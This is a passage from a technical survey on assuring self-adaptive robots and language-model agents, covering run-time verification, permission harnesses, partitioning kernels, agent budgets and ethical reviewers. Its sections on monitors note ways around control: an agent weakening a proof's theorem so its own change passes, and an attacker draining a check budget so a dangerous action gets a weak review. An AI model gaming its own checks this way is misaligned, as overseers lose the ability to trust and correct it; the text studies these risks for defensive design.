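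A short list also wastes performance. If the brakes deliver 0.7 m/s², the robot could safely drive at 1.33 m/s, but the list limits it to 1.15 m/s. More seriously, the list covers only the faults someone anticipated. A list of braking strengths has no entry for brakes that grip on one side and make the robot swerve, so the adaptation manager might pick an entry that doesn't describe the robot.

### Verification while the system runs

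A system can instead verify a configuration when it needs it. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) tests this on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the ocean, such as salinity. For every 10 m it travels, the vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules. The adaptation manager can switch each sensor on or off and choose among 21 speeds from 1 to 5 m/s, which gives 7 × 21 = 147 configurations with at least one sensor on.

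The vehicle began with sensors 2 and 3 on and a speed of 2.8 m/s. The researchers cut sensor 3 from four measurements a second to one. The adaptation manager put the new rate into a probabilistic model of the sensors and used a model checker to calculate measurements and energy for all 147 configurations. It discarded those that broke either requirement and chose the best of the rest using a formula that weighs energy against speed. The vehicle switched sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, then sped up to 3.2 m/s.

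If the vehicle had kept its original configuration, it would have taken only 13 of the 20 required measurements per 10 m. In two later faults, it would have taken 15 and 7. Leaving all three sensors on would have met the measurement requirement but exceeded the energy limit.

Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 s on a laptop. If the adaptation manager finds no acceptable configuration within 2 s, it sets the speed to zero. Calinescu and colleagues verified this fallback before deployment, since it doesn't depend on how the sensors later behave. After every change, their software also updates its assurance case, the structured argument that the system meets its requirements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends the same practice.

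The experiment shows that run-time verification can be fast enough for a slow vehicle with a modest number of options. The researchers assumed that the vehicle carries out commands correctly and on time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real one would. The requirements also concern expected values, so a 10 m stretch could still yield fewer than 20 measurements.

Checking time grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. Even 1.5 s would be too long for the inspection robot, which covers 2.25 m in that time at full speed. It would have to slow down before verifying.

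Run-time verification is also only as reliable as its checks. In RoboSAPIENS the check relies partly on tests, and *UAMTERS* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied how to generate tests rather than whether those tests catch faults. It proposes mutation analysis, in which engineers plant faults and count how many the tests detect. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) lists four real robots available to the project, so such checks need not be limited to simulation.

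### A fixed safety envelope

Because the proof for the recoverable set doesn't depend on the mission controller, engineers can retrain that controller, replace it or let it learn during operation, provided that the monitor, the safety controller and their operating assumptions stay the same. Of the three approaches, this one needs the least new verification and allows the most freedom. The Safety Critical Systems Club recommends a set of test situations with a minimum performance in each, but acknowledges that an update that helps in common situations may do harm in rare ones. That risk is easier to accept when the architecture tolerates the worst errors.

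If the engineers had cautiously assumed a braking deceleration of 0.5 m/s² from the start, wear that reduced it to 0.75 m/s² would have required no adaptation. But the robot would also have been limited to 1.15 m/s when its brakes were new.

A fixed envelope fails when the change affects the machine or its surroundings rather than the mission controller. Fraunhofer criticizes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules for automated cars, for this reason. The rules depend on a maximum deceleration, which should differ on dry, wet and snowy roads, so a single value is too cautious on some roads or too optimistic on others.

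Fraunhofer proposes a separate component that adjusts the safeguards to current conditions, while the adaptation manager handles performance. Engineers still decide what risk is acceptable and write the rules that the component follows. This design would suit the inspection robot well. The navigator could not change the envelope, and the braking figure inside it would come from the list that engineers verified in advance.

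### If the wear estimate is wrong

All of this depends on knowing how worn the brakes are. Suppose the adaptation manager estimates a braking deceleration of 0.75 m/s², but the true figure is 0.65. At 1.37 m/s the robot then needs 1.99 m to stop. If it detects an obstacle 1.8 m away, it will hit it at 0.5 m/s, even though the calculation was correct for the estimated deceleration.

Underestimating the braking only makes the robot slower than necessary, so the adaptation manager should assume the weakest braking that the evidence allows. If the measurements are consistent with anything from 0.65 to 0.85 m/s², the speed limit should be 1.29 m/s. This makes the robot 0.08 m/s slower, but the guarantee then holds across the whole range.

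Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, developed this idea for run-time verification. They warn that single estimates can lead to invalid reconfiguration decisions, because the calculations that follow may amplify an error. Their method learns a range for each uncertain rate and verifies the system over the whole range. For events that recur, it combines earlier beliefs with observations:

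estimated rate = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t).

Here n is the number of events observed in time t, λ₀ is the rate that engineers expected, and t₀ is the weight they give that expectation, measured in minutes of observation. Suppose they expected one failure per 100 minutes and the robot has had three in 100 minutes. If they give their expectation a weight of 100 minutes, the estimate is two failures per 100 minutes. If they can only say that the weight is between 50 and 200 minutes, the estimate lies between 1.7 and 2.3 failures per 100 minutes.

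Catastrophic failures need different treatment because the robot should never observe one. Engineers supply partial beliefs, such as how confident they are that the failure rate is below a certain value, and the method finds the lowest and highest estimates consistent with those beliefs. The range still depends on the beliefs being sound.

Zhao and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle that inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleans them if needed. It had to keep the probability of catastrophic failure at or below 5% and have enough energy to finish. At the third chain, every plan met both requirements, so the vehicle chose the one that cleaned the most chains. The first attempt failed, and when the vehicle recalculated, that plan no longer met both requirements. A second failure ruled out more plans, and the third attempt succeeded. The simulation shows how the method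 responds to failed attempts, but a single mission can't show how often the method's ranges contain the true values.

A range doesn't help if the measurements are biased. If the robot measures its braking by how quickly its wheels stop turning, it will overestimate its braking when a wheel locks and slides across the floor.

### Agents that write their own tools

Language-model agents can change themselves more freely than robots, because they can write new code while they work. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon that lets agents do this without gaining new permissions. L3M is a harness, the software that turns a model's requests into actions such as reading a file or fetching a web page. It is written in Lean 4, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs about them, so its theorems are about checks in the code that actually runs.

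A person first gives an agent a grant listing what it may use. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each of these permissions, and every operation that interacts with the outside world requires the matching token. An agent without network permission isn't offered a tool for fetching web pages.

Suppose an agent keeps searching through files for unfinished work. It can write a program to do the search and use it as a tool the next time it starts. L3M first checks that the program contains only approved building blocks, so the program can't create its own tokens. It then checks that the program declares every kind of access it uses and that the agent already holds tokens for all of them. A search program that also sent its results to a website without declaring network access would fail the second check. These checks form a safety envelope for permissions, and the agent may write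 any tool that stays within it.

Eisenach and colleagues prove that when one agent creates another, the new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, and that no agent can issue a grant to itself. They also prove that every descendant's permissions stay within the top agent's grant plus each ancestor's own branches and mail permissions. The top agent's grant alone is not a sufficient limit because a child legitimately receives access to its parent's own branches of the shared repository, which the parent's grant doesn't list. The theorem about descendants doesn't cover permissions that a person grants later.

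The budget theorem is narrower. L3M measures budgets in model calls, which a parent lends to its children. For one batch of loans, Eisenach and colleagues prove that

(sum of the children's limits) + (what the parent has left) ≤ (the parent's limit).

If a parent with 100 calls lends 30 to one child and 50 to another, it can therefore keep at most 20. The proof doesn't cover later loans and repayments. If a bookkeeping error credited the parent with calls that a retired child had already spent, the agents could exceed 100 calls in total without contradicting the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues state this limitation and say that proving the limit for a whole run requires a further invariant, a property that every later step preserves.

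L3M's guarantees also depend on trusting the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, Git, six small C files and the person who writes the first grant. An automatic check of the source code, rather than a theorem, prevents programs from forging tokens. The theorem about self-written tools covers only the building blocks that a program names directly. Eisenach and colleagues argue and test, but do not prove, that the checks together contain a malicious program, and they have no safety theorem for a whole session. If the model follows hostile instructions from a web page, it can still do anything its grant allows.

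Eisenach and colleagues also measured how much the restrictions reduced performance, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. With a general-purpose command shell and no review, agents in L3M solved 41.7% of tasks within three attempts. With only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, they solved 27.0%. Without self-written programs they solved 24.3%, a difference of about one task, which is little evidence that self-extension helped. Claude Code, an established harness, solved 59.5% with its permission checks off, although Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M for performance.

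### Who may change the monitor?

Proofs offer little protection against an agent that can edit the theorems. In L3M, a change that breaks a theorem doesn't build, but an agent with access to the source could weaken the theorem so that the change builds. For example, it could rewrite the budget theorem to let a parent lend 120 calls out of 100, and the proof checker would accept a correct proof of the new statement. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent being improved must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

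*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) turns this into a general rule. An agent may propose changes to itself, but it cannot write to its permissions, its evaluator, its resource limits, the audit log or the shutdown mechanism. These run under a separate administrative identity and, for high-risk systems, on a separate machine or behind another security boundary. The evaluator keeps some of its test tasks hidden so the agent can't tailor a change to them. The paper proposes this design but doesn't implement it, so it offers no evidence of how well the separation would withstand a capable agent.

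Yang also suggests that a reduction in authority can take effect at once, while an increase needs the owner's approval. The same rule would work for the inspection robot's monitor. The adaptation manager could lower the braking figure by itself, because a lower figure makes every distance check stricter, but only a technician could raise it, after fitting new brakes. A bad estimate might still fail to slow the robot enough, but it could never make the monitor more permissive than it was under the last figure a person approved.

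Whoever approves a change also has to decide what happens if it fails. In many cases, the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests returning to the last configuration known to be good, but not when the change was meant to repair a serious flaw. For example, restoring the last good configuration of the robot with worn brakes would let it travel at 1.5 m/s again, a speed from which it can no longer stop in time. The Club therefore also asks that every system have a safe state it can maintain for a considerable period.

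## What stops one component from starving or corrupting another?

The inspection robot's guarantee assumes that the brakes take effect within 0.4 s of an obstacle coming into range. If the monitor shares a computer with the navigation software, meeting that limit depends on software nobody has verified. The navigation software could overwrite the monitor's memory or use so much processor time that the monitor runs late, and partitions are meant to prevent both.

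### Partitions in space and time

Aircraft designers faced this problem when they began to run several functions on one computer. In older airliners the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system each had its own computer, so a fault in one rarely reached another. Sharing a computer saves weight, power and money but removes that barrier. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, proposed that a shared computer should contain faults as effectively as a system in which every partition has its own processor and dedicated wires to the others. Rushby had brought a similar idea to computer security in 1981 with the separation kernel, a small privileged program that makes one machine behave like several.

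Partitioning in space protects memory. Each time a program uses a memory address, the processor's memory management unit checks the address against a table that only the kernel can change. If the navigator tries to write to the address that holds the monitor's braking figure, the hardware blocks the write and the kernel takes over.

Devices need the same protection. According to Rushby, the Clementine spacecraft was lost when a software fault sent garbage data over an unguarded bus, and a device on the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

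Partitioning in time protects access to the processor. The kernel sets a timer before it hands the processor to a partition, and takes the processor back when the timer runs out. The supervised program must not have access to this timer. The Magellan spacecraft had a watchdog, a timer that resets the computer unless the software keeps restarting it. A design fault left one of Magellan's programs in a loop that did nothing except restart the watchdog.

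Taking back the processor may not free everything the other components need. If the planner's time runs out while it has locked the connection to the motors, the safety controller can't send a braking command. The kernel could break the lock, but the motor controller might then be halfway through an instruction. Rushby therefore recommends giving a shared device its own partition, which serves the other partitions and never lets any of them hold the device. In Safe-ROS, the interceptor between the navigator and the motors would be a natural candidate for that role.

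### What aviation and car standards ask for

ARINC 653 is the main avionics standard for operating systems that host partitions. Engineers using it draw up a fixed timetable before flight that gives each partition one or more windows, and the operating system repeats this timetable for as long as it runs. Wind River (2022), which sells such a system, lists the Boeing 787 among the aircraft that use it.

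A fixed timetable is predictable but rigid, because every task has to run at a multiple of the basic rate and programmers may have to cut long tasks into pieces. The alternative is to give each task a priority and always run the most urgent one that is ready. Priority scheduling handles irregular work better, but it makes it harder to show that every task will always meet its deadline. Rushby's example is the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission, which had communication breakdowns because of priority inversion, where an urgent task has to wait for a resource held by a less urgent one.

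The ARINC 653 standard mostly describes the interface between applications and the operating system. Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, quotes a warning in the standard that compliance does not assure robust partitioning, so engineers have to demonstrate that separately.

In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, "freedom from interference" means that no failure in one element can cascade into another and violate a safety requirement. The standard covers failures that spread through memory, timing or the exchange of information. If a carmaker can't show freedom from interference between entertainment software and braking software on the same chip, it must develop both to the stricter level.

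The same rule would be unworkable for the inspection robot because, without partitions, engineers would have to verify the navigator as thoroughly as the monitor, which they can't do. Freedom from interference covers only failures that spread from one component to another, not common-cause failures such as a blinded LiDAR.

### A timetable for the robot

The LiDAR delivers a scan every 100 ms, so a timetable of the same length suits the robot. One possible division is:

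| Time after the scan | Partition | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0–60 ms | Planner | Reads the scan and proposes a command |
| 60–75 ms | Ethical reviewer | Checks the proposal against its rules |
| 75–85 ms | Monitor and safety controller | Check the stopping distance, then pass the command or brake |
| 85–95 ms | Adaptation manager | Continues its analysis of brakes and sensors |
| 95–100 ms | Spare | Absorbs the time the kernel needs to switch partitions |

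In the worst case, an obstacle comes within range just after a scan. The next scan arrives 100 ms later, the monitor finishes 85 ms after that, and the brakes may take another 215 ms to act. The total is 0.4 s, which gives a stopping distance of 1.725 m.

Suppose the planner gets stuck on a difficult scene. After 60 ms the kernel stops it, and the robot has no new command in this cycle. The monitor still starts on time and checks whether the previous command remains safe.

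Now remove the enforcement, so that each component starts when the one before it finishes. The planner takes 560 ms instead of 60, everything after it moves back by 0.5 s, and the total delay becomes 0.9 s. The robot needs

1.5 × 0.9 + 1.5² / 2 = 1.35 + 1.125 = 2.475 m

to stop. If the LiDAR first detects a drum at 1.8 m, the robot hits it at nearly 1.2 m/s. Nobody has changed a line of the monitor's code, and its proof contains no mistake. The proof assumed a delay of at most 0.4 s, and that assumption is now false.

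The timetable also limits the adaptation manager. The underwater vehicle that verified its own configurations needed up to 1.5 s of computing on a laptop. With 10 ms of each 100 ms cycle on a similar processor, the same work would take up to 150 cycles, or 15 s.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

These partitions are only as reliable as the kernel that enforces them. seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of verified code, is the kernel with the strongest evidence. In 2009 its developers proved that the C code does exactly what its specification describes. Further proofs, summarized in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, extend this to the machine code on some processors. They also show that one component can't change another's data, block its access to resources or obtain its secrets without authorization. The Foundation knows of no functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years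 of use.

Proof coverage varies by processor. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification effort, completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm in August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026). The proofs also assume a correct set-up. If an engineer gives the navigator write access to the monitor's memory, the kernel will allow the writes, as specified.

Proofs about time came much later than proofs about memory. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, acknowledged in *seL4 State of the Union* (2020) that the verification did not address temporal isolation. A newer version of the kernel enforces processor budgets. For example, Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes a network driver that may use 2 microseconds in every 10, or a fifth of the processor's time, however urgent its work. In June 2026 Proofcraft proved this version functionally correct on RISC-V processors, and the port to 64-bit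 Arm was still in progress that summer. The proof shows that the kernel handles budgets as specified, but engineers still have to analyse the robot's monitor to determine whether 10 ms is enough for it.

The proofs leave out several things that matter to a robot:

- They assume that the hardware works, and that about 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.
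- They cover only a single processor core.
- They assume that no device misuses direct access to memory. A learned planner often runs on a graphics processor, which has such access. Hardware that restricts it exists, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* excludes that hardware from every verified set-up.
- They don't cover information that leaks through timing.

In July 2026 the developers fixed a flaw in one of these gaps. On some 32-bit Arm systems, a program could crash the kernel, and every partition with it, by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates the flaw as critical and lists verified configurations among those affected, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works correctly. A program needed considerable authority to trigger the flaw, and seL4's standard frameworks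 don't grant that authority. The next release fixed more problems that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting several of them.

AI may shrink these gaps by reducing the work that proofs require. The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, though people had already proved those theorems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) uses AI agents to verify a small operating system against a hardware model that includes address translation and direct memory access. seL4's proofs rely partly on assumptions about both.

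### Shared caches and wrong data

A stricter form of Rushby's benchmark requires that software in one partition affect neither the behaviour nor the performance of software in another. Modern processors make the performance requirement very hard to meet. They keep recently used data in caches, small fast memories that all partitions on a core share. When the planner runs, it pushes the monitor's data out of the cache, and the monitor must then fetch it from slower memory. Suppose the monitor takes 4 ms when its data is in the cache and 9 ms when it isn't. A 10 ms slot covers both cases, but an engineer who tested the monitor with the planner idle might have chosen a 5 ms slot, which would be too short once the planner was running.

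*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes how a kernel could stop one program from slowing another through shared caches. The kernel can reserve parts of the larger caches for each partition. The smallest caches are too small to divide, so the kernel has to empty them at every switch and then wait until a fixed time to start the next partition. The x86 and Arm processors tested earlier lacked some of the necessary instructions. Sison's group now has an open RISC-V design that includes them, and the proof that seL4 provides this protection is under way. Sison's main concern is spying, since one program can signal to another by slowing it down, but the same slowdown can make a monitor late.

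Interference between components is worse on a processor with several cores. If the planner and the monitor run at the same time on different cores, they compete for the same path to memory, and a schedule that divides up one core's time does not prevent this.

Partitions do not stop a component from sending wrong data through a permitted channel. Suppose the monitor takes the free distance from the planner's map instead of the LiDAR. If the planner reports 3 m when a drum stands 1 m away, the monitor approves the command. Rushby advises verifying the receiving component on the assumption that the sender may write anything into their shared memory. The monitor therefore needs its own reading from the LiDAR.

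Old data is easier to detect. Rushby describes a proposal by Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time systems, to label each measurement with the time when it stops being accurate enough to use. If the monitor's calculation allows for 15 cm of travel since the last scan, then at 1.5 m/s a distance reading is usable for 0.1 s. After that, the monitor should treat it as missing.

### Budgets for language-model agents

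A software agent that keeps retrying a failed step is like the planner that overruns, except that it may also spend money. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) considers agents that manage a company's servers. One threat it lists is a repair loop that repeatedly restarts the same service or starts so many tasks that it exhausts a quota. The paper proposes limits on how often an agent may act, caps on its budget, and circuit breakers that halt the agent when they detect a pattern such as five restarts in ten minutes. It presents a design but no measurements.

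An agent needs several limits because each one leaves some failures unchecked. A cap on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, stops an agent that reasons in circles but doesn't prevent a single ruinous purchase. A spending cap prevents that purchase but not a thousand free emails. A cap on tool calls stops the emails, but a single call can still hang for an hour without a time limit. The agent must also be unable to raise its own limits, as in L3M.

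The monitor gets a new 10 ms processor slot in every cycle, however badly the planner behaves. But an agent's budget of money and tokens isn't replenished, so an agent that wastes it early may leave nothing for the checks on its last and most consequential action.

### Choosing how much checking to buy

Every check uses resources that the task could have used. If the robot's ethical reviewer needed 30 ms instead of 15, the planner would have only 45 ms left. For an agent, the shared resource is money. Suppose it has $10, each step costs 4 cents, and a review by a large model costs 6 cents. The agent can take 250 steps without reviews but only 100 if every step is reviewed. If it pays for a review only on the one step in ten that changes something, it can take about 217.

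Arbiter-K, a research system for controlling agents, makes this choice separately for each action. It develops an architecture that Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *From Craft to Constitution*, in which a rule-based kernel treats the language model's output as a mere proposal. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Craft to Kernel*, give each session a "reliability budget", which consists of a maximum computing cost and a limit on the remaining risk. For every proposed action, the kernel picks one of five levels of checking:

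1. no check;
2. a simple rule, such as a search for forbidden words;
3. a review by a small model;
4. a review by a large model;
5. approval by a person.

The kernel bases its choice on how critical the action is and how much of the budget remains. This is sensible when the budget is ample, but if a session has used most of its budget on trivial actions, a dangerous action near the end may get a less demanding check than it would have had at the start. An attacker could deliberately cause this. Reserving enough of the budget before the task begins for a few demanding checks would prevent it, much as the robot's timetable reserves 10 ms for the monitor.

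Wen and colleagues tested Arbiter-K on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, by replaying 1,914 unsafe actions from successful attacks. OpenClaw's own rules blocked 6.17% of them, and adding Arbiter-K raised this to 92.95%. With Arbiter-K, the system also allowed fewer harmless actions, 277 of 312 (88.78%) compared with 290 (92.95%) under OpenClaw's rules alone. Most of the extra refusals involved delegating work to another session, changing a calendar or sending messages.

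These results are good evidence for Arbiter-K's rules, but they provide no evidence for its reliability budget because none of the experiments tested how the kernel allocates it. The researchers assigned the five levels' estimates of risk reduction, from "low" to "maximal", without measuring them. In a comparison of individual parts, one set of rules alone blocked 93.0% of the unsafe actions, which suggests that checks that need little compute provided most of the protection against these attacks. The recorded actions came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind current models. Replaying a recorded action also can't show whether a blocked agent would have found another route.

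### When the budget runs out before the check is complete

A system has to do something when time or money runs out and the check has no answer yet. Its designers can choose among several fallbacks:

- Refuse the action. This suits a payment, which can usually wait.
- Allow the action. This keeps the task moving, but an attacker then only has to make the check slow.
- Accept the result of a cheaper check. This is reasonable for reading a public web page and reckless for deleting a database.
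- Carry on with the last action or plan that passed. The robot can do this only while the earlier check still holds, which at 1.5 m/s isn't long.
- Pause and ask a person to decide or to extend the budget. People may take minutes or hours, so this works only if the system can wait safely.

Refusal is the best default for any irreversible action, and it doesn't have to end the session. Many agent systems abandon the whole session when a check fails. Arbiter-K refuses only the single action and returns the reason to the agent, which took about 250 to 300 tokens on average in tests by Wen and colleagues. The agent can keep the work it did before the refusal, which made up 74% and 58% of the full session's tokens on the two sets of attacks they measured.

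Refusing an action is harder in the middle of a job. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, and its budget runs out after it has deleted half of the old ones. Stopping there leaves the records worse off than finishing or never starting, just as breaking a lock can leave a motor controller halfway through an instruction. The budget therefore has to include enough to finish or undo the job, and the kernel should reserve that amount before it allows the first deletion.

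## How does a separate ethical reviewer decide what is allowed?

The inspection robot's timetable allows the ethical reviewer 15 ms to judge each proposal. The monitor that runs after it compares two distances, but an ethical reviewer has no such quantity to measure. Its designers must therefore choose which facts matter, how to express the norms and what happens when two norms conflict.

### Arkin's governor for armed robots

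Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the first implemented ethical reviewer to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech. Arkin called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe bounds. The ethical governor sits between an armed robot's control software and its weapons and examines every proposal to use lethal force.

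The governor works from a list of constraints. Some are prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals under the laws of war. Others are obligations from the rules of engagement for a particular mission, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. For each proposed attack, the governor takes these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
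2. If any prohibition applies, it suppresses the attack.
3. If no obligation applies, it suppresses the attack.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep collateral damage acceptable. If it finds none, it suppresses the attack.
5. Otherwise it lets the attack go ahead with that weapon and release point.

After the governor suppresses an action, the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports the constraint responsible to the planning software and the operator. Step 3 makes the governor stricter than a list of bans, because even an attack that breaks no rule is allowed only if a rule requires it.

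Arkin's group demonstrated the governor only in simulation, on a drone whose software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one test, the governor suppressed an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

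The governor allowed that risk because of how it handles proportionality, the requirement that harm to civilians not be excessive for the military gain. Each target has a "military necessity" from 1 to 5, and a table gives the collateral damage acceptable at each level, from none at 1 to high at 5. The group described these values as hypothetical. The search also starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that passes. In the prototype's figures, the bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet, while a missile was 20% effective and had a 20-foot radius. The governor minimizes the harm from a given weapon but doesn't compare the harm from different weapons, so it never considered the missile once the bomb had passed.

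*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional. A table of people's judgements about proportionality doesn't cover situations nobody considered. Dennis and Fisher draw attention to the earlier step of identifying targets. Arkin's group assumed that the robot can do this accurately, and its case studies supplied the identifications in advance, so the simulations tested only the governor's logic. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such a project, and that he didn't know whether the US Department of Defense would use the design.

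### Simulating the consequences

A list of constraints covers only the situations its designers thought of. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) instead gave a robot a consequence engine, a simulator that predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and everyone nearby. Its inputs are the current positions and headings, a map of hazards and a set of candidate actions. It rates each action's danger to the robot and to the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

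Winfield and colleagues give the example of a person walking towards a hole, with a robot close enough to intervene:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

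A short rule then selects the action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a low-speed collision is less dangerous for the human than falling into the hole.

The rule gives the human absolute priority. If one action rated 10 for the robot and 3 for the human, and another rated 0 and 4, the robot would choose the second and destroy itself to improve the human's rating by one point. The engineers assigned the points, and whether that choice is right depends on what a point means.

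Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. One robot had the engine, and others without it played the humans. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square that the "humans" could not detect. The trials were physical, but a motion-tracking system supplied the positions, and the simulator ran on a laptop rather than on the robot. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half-second cycle it could simulate 300 s of movement, enough to test about 30 actions for 10 s each.

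The researchers had 30 actions to rate, so they replaced the hand-written scores with a formula. One term drew the robot towards its destination, and a stronger one drew it towards any robot in danger.

On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When a second robot, acting as a "human", headed for the hole, the first intercepted it every time, coming so close that the second robot's collision avoidance turned it away. The researchers then sent two "humans" towards the hole at once, both the same distance from it. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

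In some of the failed runs, the robot tried to reach both and arrived too late for either. Winfield (2014) calls this "dithering" in the blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*. The engine starts afresh every half-second with no record of its earlier choices, so the robot keeps switching between two equal dangers. The successful runs were due to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier, and the robot was already on its way when the other appeared.

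Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing which of the two to save, but left it out because they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is reasonable, but a rule that the robot must stick to whichever choice it makes needs no ethical theory, and it would probably have turned many of the 14 failures into rescues.

Winfield does not claim that the robot is ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept. The trials were unusual in using hardware, and Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had equipped real robots with moral principles. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield later rewrote the scoring as logic so that they could examine it with a model checker.

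### An arbiter with several sources of evidence

Dennis and Fisher propose several evidential reasoners, each built to assess one ethical feature, and a single arbiter that decides. They propose separate reasoners because simulation can't assess every feature. For example, a simulator can predict that someone will fall into a hole, but not that they will feel spied on. Dennis and Fisher also argue that simulation can't establish risks to a person's autonomy, and that it is unlikely to be enough for judging what a family member or a health worker should be told.

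The control software submits its options. Each evidential reasoner translates its findings about them into logical statements or equations. The arbiter then applies explicit rules to these and returns its decision.

Suppose the inspection robot has to pass the open changing room. It can go past with the camera on, go past with the camera off, or wait. The privacy reasoner reports that the first option would record a person. The safety reasoner reports that the second option is safe because the LiDAR is enough to avoid a collision. A third reports that waiting would delay a leak inspection. If the arbiter's rules put privacy above convenience and urgent inspections above waiting, it picks the second option.

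This division lets engineers verify the arbiter's rules without verifying the accuracy of the evidence, and trace an error to its source. If the privacy reasoner misclassifies a changing room as a store cupboard, the arbiter will wrongly approve the camera despite applying its rules correctly.

The rules can be hard to write. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system that learns from ethicists' judgements how to choose between two actions. It scores both actions on each ethical feature and uses the differences to determine which is preferable. For a care robot with only six possible actions, the resulting principle divided the possibilities into 13 regions, each with its own combination of features. Designers also disagree about what counts as an ethical feature. GenEth's care robot treats "readiness", which mainly means battery charge, as one, alongside "good".

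A reviewer that can only veto plans may also miss actions that ethics requires. Dennis and Fisher imagine a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot should perhaps check that the owner knows the risks and then not interfere, but no planner would propose that conversation, so the reviewer would have nothing to approve. It would need a way to request new options.

Dennis and Fisher did not implement the arbiter, and they acknowledge that the architecture solves none of these problems by itself.

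### GRACE and the case against a single policy

Arkin's governor checks an action after the control software has chosen it. GRACE, designed by Jahn and colleagues, determines which actions are permissible before the agent chooses, and also checks the action after it is chosen.

Most agents choose actions with a single policy, π, that maps everything they have observed and remembered, b, to an action: a = π(b). Jahn and colleagues use the term "flattening" for making this policy handle moral limits as well as goals. They argue that flattening makes it hard to see or contest how the policy weighs the two, makes moral behaviour brittle in unfamiliar situations, and forces engineers to verify the entire policy because there is no separate moral part to check.

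There is also a philosophical reason to separate ethical review from the pursuit of goals. Effectiveness, prudence, law and morality involve different kinds of "ought", and no agreed scale converts one into another. An agent must still combine them, since it can perform only one action at a time. GRACE always puts moral limits first and lets the agent pursue its goals within them. This order is itself a moral position, because it means no gain in the task, however large, can justify crossing a limit.

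GRACE replaces the single policy with three steps:

Φ = MM(o)

a′ = DMM(Φ, o)

a = Guard(a′, Φ, o)

Here o is the current observation. The Moral Module (MM) derives Φ, the set of permissible types of action. The Decision-Making Module (DMM), which contains the original agent, proposes the action a′ that best serves its goals within Φ. The Guard checks a′ against Φ and either passes it on as the final action, a, or rejects it and calls the DMM again. Each module keeps its own memory.

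The Moral Module works with types of action because moral reasons apply at that level. People have reasons to respect privacy, for example, but not to produce a particular string of words. The Guard must therefore check whether a specific act, such as dialling a number, belongs to a permitted type, such as reporting a danger. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that this check may be exact in some settings and "probabilistic at best" in others.

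The Moral Module derives Φ using a reason theory based on the work of the philosopher John Horty. The theory consists of facts that can count as reasons, default rules that link each reason to a type of action, and priorities between the rules. The module finds the rules whose reasons are present, then drops any that conflict with a higher-priority rule among them.

### A therapy assistant with three rules

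Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary AI therapist, which they stress is not an endorsement of such products. It begins with two rules:

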